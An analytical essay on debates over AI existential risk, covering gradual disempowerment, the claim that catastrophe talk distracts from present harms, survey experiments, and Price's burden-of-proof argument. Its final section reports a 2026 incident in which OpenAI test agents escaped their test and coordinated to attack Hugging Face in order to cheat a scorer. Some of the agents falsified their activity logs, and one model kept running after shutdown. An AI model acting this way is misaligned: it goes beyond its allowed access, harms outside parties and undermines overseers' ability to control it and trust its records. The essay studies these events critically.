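Some researchers who worry about existential risk reject the division between structural harms and catastrophic ones. The UK discussion paper of 2023 already contained this idea. It described two ways of losing control of AI: AI systems could actively seek influence, or people could hand over decisions bit by bit because AI is cheaper or works better, until taking control back becomes too difficult. Society could then drift against its long-term interests without any developer intending it. Annex A likewise lists overreliance among possible paths to catastrophe.

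Atoosa Kasirzadeh developed the point in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. In a decisive catastrophe, one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or cripples humanity. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions interact and weaken a society's ability to recover, until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Her example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic upheaval and violations of rights. The Turing Institute paper also lists most of these harms. If she is right, governments that deal with them early are also reducing existential risk.

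Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over those roles, that dependence weakens, and so does people's leverage. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

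The changes could also reinforce one another. Companies that no longer depend on human labour could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the trend. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or deceiving anyone. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of influence as an existential risk because they think it could become permanent.

This work is no longer marginal in safety research. Kasirzadeh and two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were in the writing group for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. The work also answers much of the Turing Institute paper's complaint, because it treats institutions, markets and the distribution of power as central to safety. A regulator persuaded by either argument would have reason to monitor market concentration and the labour market as closely as biological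 weapons.

But both arguments treat structural harms as important mainly because of what they might lead to. Kasirzadeh's example has no heading for environmental damage. Kulveit and colleagues worry that humanity as a whole will lose influence it now has, while Domínguez Hernández and colleagues focus on people who already have little. A mine can poison a community's water, and a content moderator can suffer lasting trauma, without either harm contributing to a global collapse. An assessor who listed only harms that could become catastrophic would omit both.

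## Does concern about catastrophe distract from present harms, and is it speculative?

No safety-focused researcher appears to have published a reply that names *Mapping the Individual, Social, and Biospheric Impacts of Foundation Models*. Several have replied to other critics who made the paper's two main charges, that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms and that the catastrophes are speculative. Either charge could be true without the other, since a real danger can still draw attention away from other problems and an imaginary one might not.

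### How the distraction is supposed to happen

Domínguez Hernández and colleagues write that speculative discourses "overwhelmingly distract from current, real-world consequences". They cite other critics for this claim but don't test it. Mhairi Aitken, one of the twelve authors, had made the same claim in *New Scientist* in June 2023, soon after the extinction statement.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that making extinction a global priority would take attention and resources from other problems. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. The essay also points out that an asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on preventing a strike because one is so unlikely.

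Richards and colleagues also describe a direct conflict between policies. Limits on the open release of models might help keep a dangerous system under control, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Richards and colleagues object to ranking existential risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but they don't want research on it to stop.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender put more weight on industry influence. In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, they argue that companies point regulators towards imaginary scenarios while AI products already contribute to wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, argues that extinction is also a financially convenient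 risk for companies to worry about, because their profits continue if AI stays controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

Loi and colleagues also examine the funding of AI safety research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in the effective altruism movement, directed $336 million to research focused on alignment. Its fellowship programme placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

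The two explanations are hard to reconcile. A Google vice president co-wrote the scarcity essay with three others, and Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, also wanted attention on current problems. Evidently some people in the industry would rather play existential risk down. The critics also disagree about which harms are being neglected. Richards and colleagues call AI's carbon emissions "minuscule" compared with those of computing as a whole, while Domínguez Hernández and colleagues list them among the neglected harms.

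### Four alleged effects

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Most of them are academic philosophers. Risto Uuk is not a neutral party, because he also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

They reconstruct the distraction argument as a claim that talk of existential risk has four effects that draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table summarizes their answers.

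| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes; funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT explains both the money and the worry | Not necessarily; money can support both kinds of work |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; many other people also signed the extinction statement | Probably not; executives already had money and power | It could, but companies in other industries do the same |
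| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Limited evidence | Probably not; companies seem to use other strategies | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Little sign of it | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they accept that some distraction is possible. For example, someone worried about bias might prioritize cleaning the training data, which someone worried about extinction might think does little good.

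Their evidence is strongest on legislation. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, ending both its work on discrimination and its reporting rules for the most powerful models. We would expect this if the real obstacle to addressing both concerns was reluctance to regulate AI at all.

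Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing about companies. They mention that Google's chief executive called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable", but a company's reaction to public embarrassment doesn't reveal what its lobbyists say in private. And where they find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused an effect, nobody had looked very hard for that evidence.

Their data on trends in attention and funding were compiled in 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after existential risk became prominent that spring. In a simple statistical model, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most related topics. It was associated with somewhat fewer searches about copyright and somewhat more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

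Grants also continued. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the league $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.

These figures rule out a collapse in support for such work. But we can't tell from them whether support would have grown faster without the extinction debate, because ChatGPT was raising interest in almost every AI topic at the time.

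### What alarming headlines do to readers

An experiment can avoid that problem, at least for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

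One group read five headlines with short opening texts about existential risks, a second read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all three groups would read the same style of writing.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the many hypotheses tested.

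| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about present harms. If anything, the first study suggests spillover, since readers of extinction stories also rated AI as more capable of causing everyday harms. In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

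One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second study, headlines about existential risk lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After correction, this drop just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051), and the larger third study found a small, insignificant increase. The drop was probably a fluke, but the article's title is slightly stronger than its results justify.

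A bigger limitation is that rating scales don't make people choose between risks. Someone can rate both bias and extinction a nine, but a minister has a fixed budget and only one summit agenda to fill. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of lobbying and news coverage. The experiments are good evidence against the claim that extinction stories make the public complacent about bias, but they barely test the scarcity that Richards and colleagues describe. Hoes was careful about this, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present ones.

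### Public concern and government remits

Later events suggest that warnings of catastrophe never distracted the public much. According to CFG's *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper on communicating AI risk, messages about extinction have failed to produce sustained public mobilisation, while people grow more concerned when they hear about closer harms such as lost jobs. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, more than three years after the extinction statement, American candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. These were largely the kind of issues the critics had called neglected.

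The critics do, however, have a clear example of a specialised government body narrowing its agenda. The UK's AI Safety Institute grew out of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

But the new remit also included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, so the government was favouring security over fairness more than future harms over present ones. The example also doesn't show that the institute would have done much about bias if nobody had worried about extinction, since the government had set it up to study the most advanced models.

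The distraction argument is therefore stronger for particular institutions than for the public or for legislation in general. When officials must choose a short list of topics, as they did at Bletchley and for the second *International AI Safety Report*, catastrophic risks can displace other subjects. Whether that is a mistake depends on how serious those risks are, and the paper calls them speculative.

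### Does a risk have to be observable?

In their conclusion, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues ask for observable evidence of risk. A month before they presented the paper, the philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued for nearly the opposite rule in *Big bang, low bar*. Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already follow this rule when they investigate many patients who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

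Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned that cold weather could make its booster rocket seals fail, but their managers overruled them. The shuttle exploded in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Even NASA management's figure would be alarming if everyone on Earth were aboard, since a one in 100,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss existential risk carry the heavier burden of proof.

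Richards and colleagues see this kind of reasoning as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If the possible harm is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice, and debate becomes pointless. Price accepts the general worry but replies that it doesn't apply here, because experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher estimated a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction.

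Loi and colleagues object that such a number is a poll of opinions about something unprecedented, unlike the odds of a coin toss, which anyone can check by tossing the coin many times. They also complain that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, multiply a guessed probability by a nearly endless number of future people and get a result that outweighs any present harm. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and likewise found "bold yet often unsubstantiated claims", including speculative calculations of catastrophe.

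The critics are right that nobody should treat 5% as a measurement, but not knowing the probability of catastrophe is a poor reason to treat it as zero. The argument also does not depend on future generations. A 1% chance of killing everyone now alive would mean 80 million expected deaths, so the probability matters far more than the number of unborn people.

Under Price's rule, a government should keep examining a danger, but the rule doesn't specify how much to spend on that danger or what to cut. Someone could agree with all of Price's article and still want the government to hire more labour inspectors.

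The rule also supports some of the Turing Institute paper's own concerns. The paper warns about lock-in, which is an argument for acting early, and for that reason calls the present "a crucial juncture." It also concedes that structural harms are hard to measure but does not conclude that governments should wait. It accepts forecasts of structural and ecological harm but asks for observable evidence of catastrophic harm.

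One possible defense of the difference is that monopolies and polluted mining regions already exist, so predicting more of them requires less extrapolation than predicting extinction. That is a reasonable argument about the strength of the evidence, but it sets a less demanding standard than the paper's conclusion does, and a catastrophic risk could meet it if early cases began to appear.

### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

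An early case of loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot readily stop, appeared two years later. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke out of the test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

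The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Agents joined in even though they had noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of what they had done, and succeeded on a small scale.

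OpenAI agreed the scope of the investigation and could redact non-public information, although METR said it mentioned every redaction that was important to its conclusions. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the breach.

Loss of control is hard to call purely hypothetical after the incident described in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Large numbers of agents pursued an aim nobody had given them, cooperated without permission and harmed an outside company. Booth reported that observers considered it the first real-world case of loss of control. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth noted that similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

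The incident doesn't show that extinction is likely. The agents were trying to get a better test score, which is very different from seeking power over people, and they depended on OpenAI's computers throughout. Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that an AI system would need something like a fully automated economy before it could do without humans, and the attack on Hugging Face didn't bring such an economy any closer.

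It does weaken another of their reassurances, that there would be "natural checkpoints" at which people would see a danger coming and step in. OpenAI passed several such checkpoints. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) traces the 64 days between the first warning signs on 26 May and the discovery of a last active model on 29 July. In late June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July they found a serious compromise of an internal system, applied partial fixes and resumed the work. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days.

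Nguyen and colleagues take this as proof that "rogue" is the wrong word. People at OpenAI set the goals, loosened the rules for some of the work and decided to carry on, so investigators should start with those decisions and leave aside the agents' supposed motives. Other reporting supports this view. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, cites a *New York Times* story that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time.

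Nguyen and colleagues warn that a story about disobedient machines can hide a company's negligence. This is a sharper version of the distraction argument than the one from 2023, which claimed that future dangers crowd out present ones. Their warning also fits the Turing Institute paper's view that risks come from institutions and commercial pressure as much as from the technology.

They go too far when they add that there is no evidence the agents "could not be controlled". OpenAI's partial fixes in early July did not prevent the attack, and four days after the company had stopped training and using its research models, it found that the last model was still running. Blaming the managers also doesn't make the agents' behaviour less worrying. Nobody at OpenAI told 700 agents to attack another company, and a firm with better managers would still need to know why the agents did it.

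The two readings lead to many of the same demands, including outside inspection, protection for employees who raise concerns, and a duty to stop a test when an alarm goes off. By November a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general had opened inquiries. Many of these officials work mainly on fraud, privacy and consumer protection, and they were now also investigating a loss-of-control incident.
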